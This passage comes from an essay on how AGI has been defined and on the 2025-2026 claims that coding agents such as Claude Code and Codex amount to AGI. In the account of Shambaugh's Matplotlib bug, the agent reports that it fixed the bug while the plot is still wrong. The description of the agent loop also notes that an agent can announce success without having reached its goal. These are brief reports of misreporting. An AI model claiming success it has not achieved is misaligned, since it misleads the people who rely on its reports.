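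Testers also have to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test a model together with its built-in tools, although they acknowledge this is a little like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a test of historical knowledge allows web searches, it measures searching. In the JustHTML job, the system would be GPT-5.2 and Codex CLI together. The model alone could have written JavaScript, but it couldn't have run the tests to find out what to fix.

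## Has the bar been lowered or raised? The argument from late 2025

By the end of 2025, whether a coding agent counted as AGI depended on the definition. On DeepMind's grid the best models were at least Emerging AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues had scored GPT-5 at 57 percent. Much of the argument therefore turned to what AGI had once meant, and whether skeptics had raised the bar from something current systems could do or companies had lowered it from something much harder.

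### The case that skeptics raised it

Some people who followed AI around 2010 remember AGI as a modest goal. They say a machine would have qualified if it could play chess and also talk about the game, including what it was like to play. It didn't need to do advanced mathematics or write software. Deep Blue was narrow because it could only play. Language models can play chess, talk about it, and do much more, so on this account they became AGI years ago.

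People who argue this way sometimes add that current systems are already weakly superintelligent. They take the average person's intelligence as normal and count anything above it as "super". By late 2025 the leading models scored above 100, the human average, on a range of IQ tests. They could also solve about half the problems in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the median score is usually zero or one out of 120.

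The claim about superintelligence fails because Bostrom's definition compares a machine with the best humans. Being better than the median person isn't enough, since half of all people are. The claim about AGI is harder to dismiss, because a machine that can both play chess and discuss it at least somewhat resembles the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's preface, which solves varied problems in varied contexts.

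A 2025 forum post, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, explains how the bar could rise without anyone intending it. Many people define AGI as AI that can do anything a human can do on a computer. Since "a human" includes Einstein, a machine that meets this definition has to match every person at whatever that person does best, which makes it a genius in every field. In a town of a thousand people, nobody could match the best performer at each of fifty tasks. Yet people call this standard "human-level" and then conclude that AGI is far away because current models can't do things that almost no humans can do either. The post proposes that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person.

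Agüera y Arcas made the same complaint in September 2026, when he said that many people who say AGI mean what he would call ASI. He thinks the early language models were general enough because language is what he calls an "AGI-complete" task. Once a system masters it, people can ask it to do an open-ended set of other things. Musser points out that human brains don't work this way, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do math, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, that explains why the models will attempt almost anything, but not how well they will do it.

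Another of Musser's interviews supports the complaint. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer now at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason "much better than us", a standard that requires superhuman ability. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and in Musser's account the field's pioneers expected machines to pass it. But they expected AGI to become ASI, so they saw the two as different stages.

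### The case that companies lowered it

Gary Marcus was making the opposite complaint before coding agents became so useful. At the start of 2025, he argued in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that the definition of AGI was imperfect but had long been reasonably clear. His own version, from May 2023, calls for a flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" those of humans. He wrote it after talking with Goertzel and Legg, who both approved it. Voss, who had contributed to the first AGI book, was also satisfied with it.

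Marcus's phrase "comparable to (or beyond)" allows for a superhuman system without requiring one, so he isn't asking for ASI. His definition also requires reliability, which the early definitions hardly mention. A system that does a job well nine times and absurdly the tenth would not meet his definition, even if its average was excellent.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tasks as part of a bet that Marcus offered to Musk. A system would have to watch a movie and explain what was going on, including the characters' motives and the plot twists. It would have to do the same for novels and work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The most demanding task was to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer could check. Many ordinary adults could follow the movie and the novel, and some could do the cooking,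 but very few could convert the proofs. If a definition of AGI has to include the average person, it can't require converting proofs.

Marcus accuses people of abandoning the older idea. OpenAI's Charter replaced flexibility with economic value, although someone could automate every job with a separate program without building anything general. The profit test in the Microsoft agreement didn't measure thinking, and he jokes that by that standard the iPhone became AGI long ago. In his view, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig fitted the definition to what AI could already do in 2023. Others, including Altman, wrote essays about the consequences of AGI without defining it.

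OpenAI's Charter is a more complicated example than Marcus suggests. It does relax the requirement of generality, since its "highly autonomous systems" could be a collection of specialists. But it also requires them to outperform humans at most valuable work, which is more than any individual can do.

Goertzel and Legg's approval is good evidence that Marcus fairly summarized what they meant by AGI. It is weaker evidence of what they meant in 2007, because they gave it sixteen years later, when ChatGPT was famous. It also doesn't supply a threshold, because "comparable to" humans leaves open which humans and on how many tasks.

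Other people remember a stricter standard. A reader of an essay by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, commented that a decade or so earlier AGI had meant a system at least as good as the average human at *all* tasks humans can do. The reader thought people with something to gain had blurred the definition. The average human is a low standard on any one task, but the word "all" makes the test severe, because a machine that was superb at everything else would fail if it had a single serious weakness.

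In spring 2026 Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argued for comparing AI with skilled people instead. He said that beating randomly selected humans isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire at random for most jobs. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all the cognitive things they do. Todd concluded that the AI of the time was impressively general but not AGI, because it was superhuman at some mental tasks and worse than almost all humans at others.

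### What anyone could have tested in 2010

People's memories of what "AGI" used to mean conflict so much that they are poor evidence. Anyone who claims that AI has passed the old test for AGI has to show that people in 2010 broadly agreed on a definition, that the definition was concrete enough to test, and that current systems meet it.

Published sources from around that time don't support this. Goertzel and Pennachin had warned that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. Legg and Hutter had an exact formula, but nobody could calculate a real system's score. The clearest candidate is a system that can learn to do any of the thousands of jobs people do, a goal Nilsson set in 2005 and Goertzel adopted in 2014. An employer could test that, and coding agents hadn't met it.

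This is a good reply to the claim that AI passed an agreed test and skeptics then changed it. It also counts against Marcus, who thinks the definition was clear all along. It can't prove wrong those who remember "AGI" meaning a system that could converse and play chess, since people may have used the term loosely in conversation and more ambitiously in print.

Nilsson asked only for acceptable work, but he wanted a machine able to learn *any* job. Hardly anyone could learn to be a surgeon, a concert pianist and a tax lawyer, even with unlimited time, so from the beginning his goal required a machine more versatile than the people it was supposed to match.

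A comment on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* suggests keeping the breadth but comparing the machine with the median human after a month of training in each computer task. This would be fairer because most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so a machine could match the untrained median human by playing terribly. After a month's training, that person would play passable amateur chess, keep simple accounts and perhaps write small programs. The standard doesn't require genius, but it is still demanding because the machine would have to reach that level in every task.

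### When changing the test is fair

Skeptics have changed their tests over the years, and sometimes they were right to. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe reported on a program that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It recognized a few common kinds of question, such as finding the missing number in a series, and was credited only for random guessing on the rest.

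The program's score did not prove that it was as intelligent as an average person, because it had none of the other abilities that people with such a score usually have. Changing the test was fair, because programs turned out to be able to pass it without having the ability that people cared about.

Something similar happened with language models, on a much larger scale. The forum commenter who suggested a month of training also recalls that people expected any system with GPT's range of skills to do everything else a person does on a computer. Instead, the models could analyze differential equations better than most people with a math degree but still get a reference wrong. The post's author answered that this weakness was already shrinking in 2025, which is a reason to recheck each supposed gap before relying on it.

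It is fair to revise a test after a machine passes it only if the critic can name the ability the test was meant to indicate and show that the machine lacks it. Ordinary people should also have that ability, or most of them would fail the new test. A revised test could reasonably require an agent to learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks, since most adults have done so. Requiring a new theory of physics would be too strict for a test of *general* intelligence, although it may be a good test of superintelligence.

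By the same rule, a skeptic who dismisses the JustHTML port should be able to name ordinary jobs that a human programmer could do and Codex can't, such as handling a receptionist's email. A second port would not resolve the dispute, however large it was.

A test that relies on jobs can also become harder without anybody changing it. A late-2025 language model could probably have done many of the small jobs clients posted on the freelancing site Upwork in 2022. But a client with a chatbot is likely to try it first and pay a freelancer only for what it can't do. The jobs still on offer are then the ones AI does badly, however good it has become. To avoid this, a test needs to specify which year's jobs it uses.

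### Why both complaints can be true

People could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Out of a hundred kinds of desk work, a system might do ninety passably, forty as well as a skilled professional, and ten better than any human. Someone who cares mainly about breadth would call it AGI because it can do ninety. Someone who requires professional work at most tasks would say no, because it meets that standard at only forty. Someone who thinks AGI should equal the best experts at virtually everything would say it is a long way off, because it beats every human at only ten.

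Both complaints can be accurate because they are about different people and different requirements. Companies that point to programming alone have dropped the breadth that the early definitions required. Critics who insist on expert performance in every field have added a requirement to those definitions, so neither group can rightly claim to be returning to the original meaning.

Marcus and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI should be general, but they disagree about how well a system must do each task to count. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted systems that made frequent mistakes, whereas Marcus requires human-level reliability on each task.

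Some of the disagreement comes from a practical worry about which definition will make people take AI seriously. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* warns that people who keep repeating "it's not AGI" will fail to notice how fast AI is improving. Todd has the opposite worry, and calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that AGI is already here. If people are told AGI has arrived and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that it was never a big deal and be unprepared for a system that can do nearly everything a human can.

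One commenter on the forum post makes a related objection, reversing its title to argue that a definition that *includes* most humans is the bad one. The commenter says people have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, so they will assume that anything called AGI has the properties they read about. The author replied that those warnings, including Bostrom's, were mostly about superintelligence. That is a fair point about Bostrom, but readers who never learned the distinction could still be confused. Both sides want to warn the public, and each thinks the other's definition will cause complacency.

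### Splitting AGI into stages

One response is to replace AGI with several terms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg proposed a single test, under which a machine is AGI if people make some effort to find a cognitive task on which it falls below human performance and can't. "Human performance" could mean a typical person's or a genius's. His later scale distinguishes minimal AGI, which performs at a typical person's level, from full AGI, which can also do what geniuses do. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If he is right, two people forecasting "AGI" may be predicting events several years apart.

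The forum post defines five terms. "Baby AGI" can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. "Weak ASI" equals the best humans, and "strong ASI" is far above them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further and mostly stopped using AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these thresholds:

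| Threshold | In words | How the model makes it measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Alone, gets as much done as the human coders would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all AI software research without humans | Has the research judgment of a staff who are all as good as the best researcher, using 1% of the computing power, and is also an Automated Coder |
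| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Far better than the best researcher | Is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, can automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
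| ASI | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Can do 95% of those jobs while being twice as far above the best human as that person is above the median professional |

The jobs in the last two rows are those that existed when the forecasters wrote, which avoids the Upwork problem as long as everyone remembers that date. A TED-AI doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. For ASI, the "median professional" is what the median would be if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admission test, trained for the profession. Otherwise it would be easier to stand out in a small or badly trained profession than in a large, competitive one.

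"Twice as far above" also needs an exact meaning. The forecasters measure ability in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group. For the Superintelligent AI Researcher, the rule is:

s<sub>AI</sub> − s<sub>top</sub> = 2 × (s<sub>top</sub> − s<sub>median</sub>)

Here *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median, so the median researcher scores 0. Suppose the best researcher scores 3, which about one person in 740 reaches if ability follows a bell curve. The gap between them is 3, so the AI has to score another 6 above the best researcher, at 9. Only about one person in nine quintillion would reach that score. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the forecasters imagine drawing researchers from an unlimited supply of parallel Earths.

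This makes the idea of superintelligence precise but not testable. Nobody can observe a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, and there is little reason to trust a bell curve that far out. The Automated Coder is much easier to recognize. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

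Coding agents had not reached even that threshold by mid-2026. In an AI Futures Project update at that time, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies about 2 times as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20 times. His simple forecast assumes that the part AI adds, which is the speedup minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting figure is uncertain, since surveys of Anthropic's staff gave 4 times and other evidence suggested much less.

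An Automated Coder has to do everything a whole staff of programmers does, so an agent that ports a library alone in an evening is still well short of one. Even an Automated Coder might be unable to do any other job.

New terms don't always end the confusion. The forecasters still put "AGI" on some of their charts, where it means TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything. By the forum post's definitions, the same system would be weak ASI.

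| What the system can do | The forum post | Legg | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an average person can do on a computer | Strong AGI | Roughly minimal AGI | No special term |
| What the best humans can do, in virtually every mental task | Weak ASI | Roughly full AGI | TED-AI, or "AGI" on charts |
| Much more than the best humans can do | Strong ASI | ASI | ASI |

The middle row is good evidence for Agüera y Arcas's complaint. Careful forecasters who know all the definitions still use "AGI" for a system that other people would call superintelligent.

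### Why people disagree more as AI gets closer

Toner would rather drop the term AGI, though she doesn't think it was always a bad one. In the early 2000s it distinguished the systems people hoped to build from programs that could only read zip codes or filter spam. The two were so different that nobody needed to know exactly where AGI began.

AI is above human level at some tasks and below it at others, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. A system can therefore satisfy one definition of AGI years before it satisfies another. People could once assume that AI would meet the various definitions at about the same time. If it had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have learned to do most jobs, pick up new skills and match human reasoning within a short period. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and current AI as inside the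 cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

On this view, people should expect more disagreement about AGI as AI approaches a group of targets that used to look like one. The disagreement doesn't have to mean that anyone has become less honest or that the word has lost a meaning it once had. Reaching some of the targets doesn't mean that the rest are close, and no one knows how long it will take to get from a system that programs well to one that can learn any job.

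Toner suggests that people name the specific change they mean. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion could talk about fully automated AI research. Someone worried about permanent job losses could talk about AI as adaptable as a human, and someone worried about losing control could talk about AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones might arrive in any order. That is easy to miss when people with different worries all say "AGI" and believe they are discussing the same event.

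Toner still recommends the term "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's. The term is also fuzzy, but she thinks superintelligence is far enough away for the term to be useful, as "AGI" was twenty years ago. The reader who remembered a stricter definition of AGI doubted this, because they had already seen misleading definitions of superintelligence.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an era of super intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order applies the new name to the same technologies that US law already defined as AI, so a system can qualify as super intelligence without getting any better. About a month later, Musk and Meta's chief executive,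 Mark Zuckerberg, used the new term on investor calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI".

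## Coding agents and the claim that AGI has arrived, November 2025 to February 2026

In the winter before President Trump's order, coding agents had improved so much that some programmers and investors said AGI had arrived. Four academics said so too, but their argument didn't depend on coding agents.

### What changed in November 2025

Several companies' models were in turn the best available in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, was the best at the end of the month. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, thinks the more important news was that coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work", though this took longer to notice. A programmer could now use one every day without spending most of the time fixing its mistakes.

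Willison credits a training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and the training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 on this. The harness may also have mattered. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Claude Code Hits Different* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, seemed to improve some weeks after it began using Opus 4.5, and he suspected that a small change to the product was responsible.

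A modest improvement in a model can greatly increase the share of long jobs an agent finishes. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent of such jobs. At 99.9 percent, it will finish about 90 percent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they help explain why people felt that agents had crossed a threshold.

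Lawson (2026) writes in *AI tribalism* that at the start of 2025 he thought language models were amusing toys with no place in real software development. A year later, Claude Code was writing about 90 percent of his code. He describes what he wants, refines a plan with the agent and lets it do the work. It still makes "dumb mistakes", but a second AI tool finds many of them, including some he says he would never have thought of, and Claude Code fixes them.

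Willison admits that he and others got carried away over the holidays. One of his projects was a version of JavaScript that runs inside Python. He calls it buggy, slow and insecure, and nobody needed it. He has since quietly retired quite a few others. The agents had largely done what he asked, but he still had to decide what was worth building.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent repeats a simple cycle, sometimes hundreds of times for one request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the cycle works in Codex, which he helps to build at OpenAI. If a user asks for a bug in a login page to be fixed, the job might go like this:

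1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of tools the model can use, rules about which files it may change, and the user's goal.
2. The model asks to see a file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the prompt.
3. The model writes a plan, using a planning tool that the harness provides.
4. The model writes a change to the code, and the harness makes the change on the user's computer.
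5. The model asks for the tests. The harness runs them and adds the results to the prompt, including any error messages.
6. The model reads the errors and writes another change. Steps 4 to 6 repeat as often as necessary.
7. The model writes a message to the user instead of asking for another tool. The harness displays the message and waits.

The model, not the harness, decides this order. It chooses which files to read, what to change, and whether a failed test calls for a small repair or a new approach. The harness only has to distinguish tool requests from messages to the user, run the commands, keep the record and enforce the permissions.

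In Bolin's account, the harness ends the loop only when the model stops requesting tool calls, so the model's output determines when the agent stops. This is more exact than ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, which says the harness decides when the loop is done. The agent can stop before reaching its goal, even if the model's final message announces success.

The harness also serves as the agent's memory. Codex sends the model the whole history of the conversation at every step, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens, and all hundred requests together contain about 5 million. Codex avoids most of the extra computation by reusing work on the parts that haven't changed. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the history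 gets too long, Codex condenses it, and the agent then works partly from a summary of what it did earlier.

### Shambaugh's plotting bug

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Its oldest open bug report was 15 years old and concerned three-dimensional scatter plots, which didn't work with logarithmic scales, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. In *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes*, Shambaugh recalls once spending a full day on the problem and making little progress. He knew that the code had to apply the scale before it projected the points into three dimensions. But that might need to happen in dozens of places across more than 20,000 lines, and he expected to need at least another week.

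On January 16, 2026, Shambaugh gave the problem to Claude Code with Opus 4.5. He told it what he knew and what needed to be done, had it make a plan, and left it to work. After 20 minutes it reported that it had fixed the bug, but Shambaugh looked at the plot and saw that it was still wrong. "There are still missing transformations somewhere," he replied. The agent worked for another ten minutes without fixing it. After four or five rounds, about 50 minutes in all, the plot was correct.

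The solution required changes in about a dozen places. The hardest to find was in a distant part of the code, where choosing a logarithmic scale automatically triggered a transformation meant for flat charts. The agent had to override it, because otherwise Matplotlib would have transformed the data twice. A logarithmic scale puts 10, 100 and 1,000 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Applying the scale again would put them at about 0, 0.30 and 0.48, which are not evenly spaced. Shambaugh knew the 3D code very well but not the code for scales, and he thinks he would have taken ages to find this.

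He then spent a few hours debugging and tidying the code, partly by hand and partly with more prompts, before submitting it to the project.

The agent found the steps by itself, since Shambaugh never told it where to look. It was much worse at recognizing when it had finished. Willison's agent could check its parser against thousands of tests, while this one needed a person to look at the picture. The job is still better evidence of problem solving than the JustHTML port, because there was no working solution to copy and everyone who had tried before had failed.

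Shambaugh concludes, "We've reached AGI and are continuing to climb." He published this several months later, after the fix had been released in a new version of Matplotlib and while he was delegating more and more of his work. He also writes that the models are still "dramatically lacking" and need steering and fact-checking. His standard for intelligence seems to be solving a problem that an expert couldn't easily solve. That is a high standard, but solving the bug is evidence of meeting it in only one field.

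### Claims based on what agents can do

One of the first claims that AGI had arrived came from Jackson Kernion, who had worked at Anthropic for more than four years. On December 26, 2025, he wrote that "Opus 4.5 is as much AGI as I ever hoped for". SmarterX (2026) reports that he had joined the company because he dreamed of building AGI. On December 27, he told skeptics that they hadn't seen what Claude Code could do. He wrote that it could write arbitrary software, reliably fix the errors it ran into, and perfectly follow any instructions.

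Kernion's criterion is what he had hoped for, which nobody else can check. His list of abilities is more useful, and it closely follows the agent loop. "Arbitrary software" is also a broader claim than it may sound, because software can do many different things. But "perfectly" is too strong, because Lawson and Shambaugh, who both admired the same agent, were still correcting its mistakes.

In *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, the developer McKay Wrigley described the same experience from a user's side, writing that "You tell it 'take me from A to B'" and it takes you there. Under the delegated-goal criterion, a system that can do this counts as AGI.

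Sequoia Capital did so explicitly in mid-January. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang wrote the firm's essay, according to *Well, That Happened Fast*, a newsletter essay from February. They write that, as investors, they lack the "moral authority" to propose a technical definition of AGI. They call their definition functional and accept that it won't settle any philosophical debates.

Grady and Huang think that a person who can figure things out needs some basic knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and the ability to keep trying until something works. They match each of these to a stage in AI development. Knowledge came from training on large amounts of text, and the public noticed it with ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. They say iteration, the last of the three, came with Claude Code and other coding agents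 at the end of 2025.

Their main example is a recruiting task rather than a programming one. A founder asks an agent to find someone to promote a product to software developers, who should be technical enough for senior engineers to respect and should enjoy being on Twitter. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn and finds hundreds of people, but titles don't show who is good at the work. It then looks for conference talks on YouTube, finds more than 50 speakers, and narrows them to about a dozen who have a real following on Twitter. Three of those have been posting less, which might mean that they are losing interest in their current jobs. One of the three has just started a new job, and another has just raised money for her own company. The agent drafts an email to the third, and the whole search takes 31 minutes.

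This story illustrates the delegated-goal criterion well because the founder specifies a result and the agent changes its method whenever one stops working. It is weaker as evidence because it ends before anyone learns whether the candidate was interested or would have been any good. Tests can show whether a parser works, but a founder might need a year to find out whether an agent had recommended the right person.

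Grady and Huang concede that agents still invent facts, lose track of context, and sometimes go confidently in the wrong direction. They estimate that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026 and expect this to reach a full day by 2028. Their practical test is whether someone can "hire" an agent. But most of their examples are separate products for separate jobs, such as Harvey for law and Juicebox for recruiting, whereas Nilsson wanted one system that could learn any job. Products like these may run on the same few models, in which case the models might be general even though each product is not.

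Gordon Seidoh Worley, a programmer who has followed discussions of AGI for 25 years, gave a fuller list of criteria in *AGI is Here*. He published it in late February 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. He believes that in 2018 he would have expected an AGI to be:

- able to think, including reasoning that is new to it
- able to plan, including actions that nobody has envisioned before
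- able to achieve goals, "including instrumental goals set by itself", meaning subgoals that it chooses on the way to a larger goal
- flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks that a human can do

Seidoh Worley thinks it is hard to deny that the new models can think, plan and achieve goals. He considers only their flexibility debatable, because they can't, for example, make a peanut butter sandwich. He attributes this more to the harness than to the model. With a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics, he thinks, the same models could make sandwiches, though each one might take millions of tokens.

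His list is more demanding than Sequoia's definition because it includes most human tasks. But a system only has to attempt them, so a model could meet the standard while doing a large share of them badly, which would not satisfy Nilsson's employers. Seidoh Worley calls the result "minimum viable AGI", after "minimum viable product", the simplest product that a company can usefully release. He accepts that it lacks much of what people expected from AGI, such as learning continuously, perceiving the world through every sense, and controlling a robot.

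Some readers objected that the models were much less competent outside programming. Another reader argued that the term "AGI" is meant to contrast with narrow AI, so a system with exceptions to its generality can't qualify. Seidoh Worley told one critic that he was alarmed by what the models could do and hoped that saying so would lead people to act on the risks. He said he was not trying to argue rigorously about what counts as AGI.

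### Claims based on breadth

Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer, also declared that AGI had arrived, but he thinks it arrived long before the coding agents. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, Sloan (2026) argues that "general" is the important word. Earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo did the one thing they were trained to do, while language models turned out to do a vast number of things, which surprised even their makers. Sloan therefore dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that their model GPT-3 could handle a wide range of language tasks.

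To support this, he imagines taking a laptop back to those researchers in 2020 and showing them the models of 2026. He has no doubt that they would call the models AGI. Perhaps they would, but this suggests that the models of 2026 would have impressed people in 2020, not that GPT-3 was already AGI.

Sloan concedes that the models can do almost nothing in the physical world and still fail at many purely mental tasks. He distinguishes their "immediate generality" from the "eventual generality" of a diligent person, who may know nothing about a job at first but will eventually learn to do it. He thinks immediate generality is enough to count as AGI. Sequoia's definition requires something closer to eventual generality, because figuring something out takes persistence.

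He also has a tactical reason for saying AGI is here. As long as it is always about to arrive, companies can keep asking for more money and electricity to reach it. If everyone agrees it has arrived, people can ask what good it has done.

Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that AGI had arrived in an invited comment in *Nature* in early February 2026. The comment is titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

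According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, it relies on accumulating evidence instead of one decisive test. The evidence is sorted into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The comment concludes that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is too much to require, since very few people reach it either. Chen, like Agüera y Arcas, thinks the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

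Chen and colleagues write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", though they admit that language models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner, a reader of the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the passage in a comment on the site's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

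Conner found this much too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and he doesn't see how the comparison with an oracle answers that. He is right that the comparison only restates the academics' position, because someone who thinks general intelligence requires autonomy would deny that such an oracle was generally intelligent.

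Conner and the academics disagree about whether a system must set its own goals, which the delegated-goal criterion doesn't require. The comparison with an oracle is more useful for considering whether a system can work out the steps. Like an oracle, the model inside Codex responds only when prompted. It becomes an agent because the harness, in effect, repeatedly prompts it for the next step. If an oracle's answers are good enough, a fairly simple loop can turn it into a system that finishes whole jobs.

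Someone who agrees with the *Nature* comment can therefore say that coding agents revealed intelligence the models already had. Sequoia could reply that people had tried such loops for months with worse models. Shambaugh recalls that before Opus 4.5, letting Claude Code run unsupervised was as likely to wreck a project as to do anything useful. On that view, keeping a long job on track is itself an ability, and earlier models didn't have enough of it.

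*Well, That Happened Fast* treats Sequoia's essay and the *Nature* comment as the same claim from two important institutions. Both say that AGI is here, but Sequoia says it arrived when agents learned to iterate, while the four academics who wrote the *Nature* comment hold that no amount of autonomy would make a system more intelligent. A philosopher's newsletter, *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates*, compares the two kinds of evidence and finds coding agents much more compelling, though with limitations.

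### Feser's reply

Within days, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) published the most thorough criticism of the *Nature* comment, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He argues that the comment's definition of intelligence has three faults. First, it may be circular, because it defines intelligence in terms of "cognitive tasks", and "cognitive" often means requiring intelligence. Second, it is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence could satisfy it. He compares this to defining gold as a yellow metal and then claiming to have found gold, when pyrite would also fit the definition. Third, it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, without saying what intelligence is. Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

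The first fault is easy to fix by replacing "cognitive tasks" with a list of tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. The objection that the definition is too broad is more serious. Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, makes a similar point with a giant lookup table like Chollet's, and concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers. Shambaugh's bug partly answers this objection, since nobody had a solution to put in a table.

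Feser doesn't think better tests would help, because he believes we already know that computers only simulate intelligence. He compares AI to a stage magician, whose audience knows that sleight of hand can't produce real magic, however astonishing the trick. He argues that a computer likewise handles symbols only by their physical form, not their meaning, so improving it can only make the simulation more convincing. This is close to Searle's Chinese room argument.

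The comparison assumes the point at issue. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand can't produce magic, but people disagree about whether processing symbols can produce understanding. Feser's view also seems to imply nothing about what an agent can do. One of his readers asked whether there was any behavior that computers would never manage because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, Feser can accept every fact about Shambaugh's bug and still deny that Claude Code is intelligent. His objection then doesn't help anyone who wants to know which jobs an agent can do.

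*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because definitions such as OpenAI's attach further conditions to AGI, including autonomy and economic value. Someone could accept that the models are generally intelligent and still think they don't meet those conditions.

### From programming to general intelligence

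The claim that coding agents are AGI needs an argument connecting the ability to program with the ability to do most of what people do. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the White House earlier in 2025, gave a short one that December in *Dice in the Air*. He reasoned that an agent that codes well can use a computer well, and can therefore do "a large and growing fraction" of the valuable tasks that people do on computers, which is one definition of AGI.

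"A large and growing fraction" may be less than most, and Ball was careful to say that his was not the only definition. A stronger version of the argument has to fill that gap. Using the reasons that Sequoia, Seidoh Worley and others gave, it might go as follows:

1. Given only a goal, a current coding agent can work out and complete the steps of a substantial programming job, and correct most of its own mistakes.
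2. The abilities it uses for this are not specific to programming. They include dividing a goal into subgoals, testing guesses, and changing course when something fails.
3. An agent that can write and run code can operate almost any software, so it can at least attempt nearly every task that people do on a computer.
4. When it does one of these tasks badly, the cause is usually missing information, tools or instructions that a better harness could supply, and not a missing mental ability.
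5. Therefore, with a suitable harness, the agent can achieve delegated goals in most kinds of computer work about as well as a competent person.
6. Any system that can do this is an AGI, whether or not it has a body or chooses its own goals.
7. Therefore a current coding agent with a suitable harness is an AGI.

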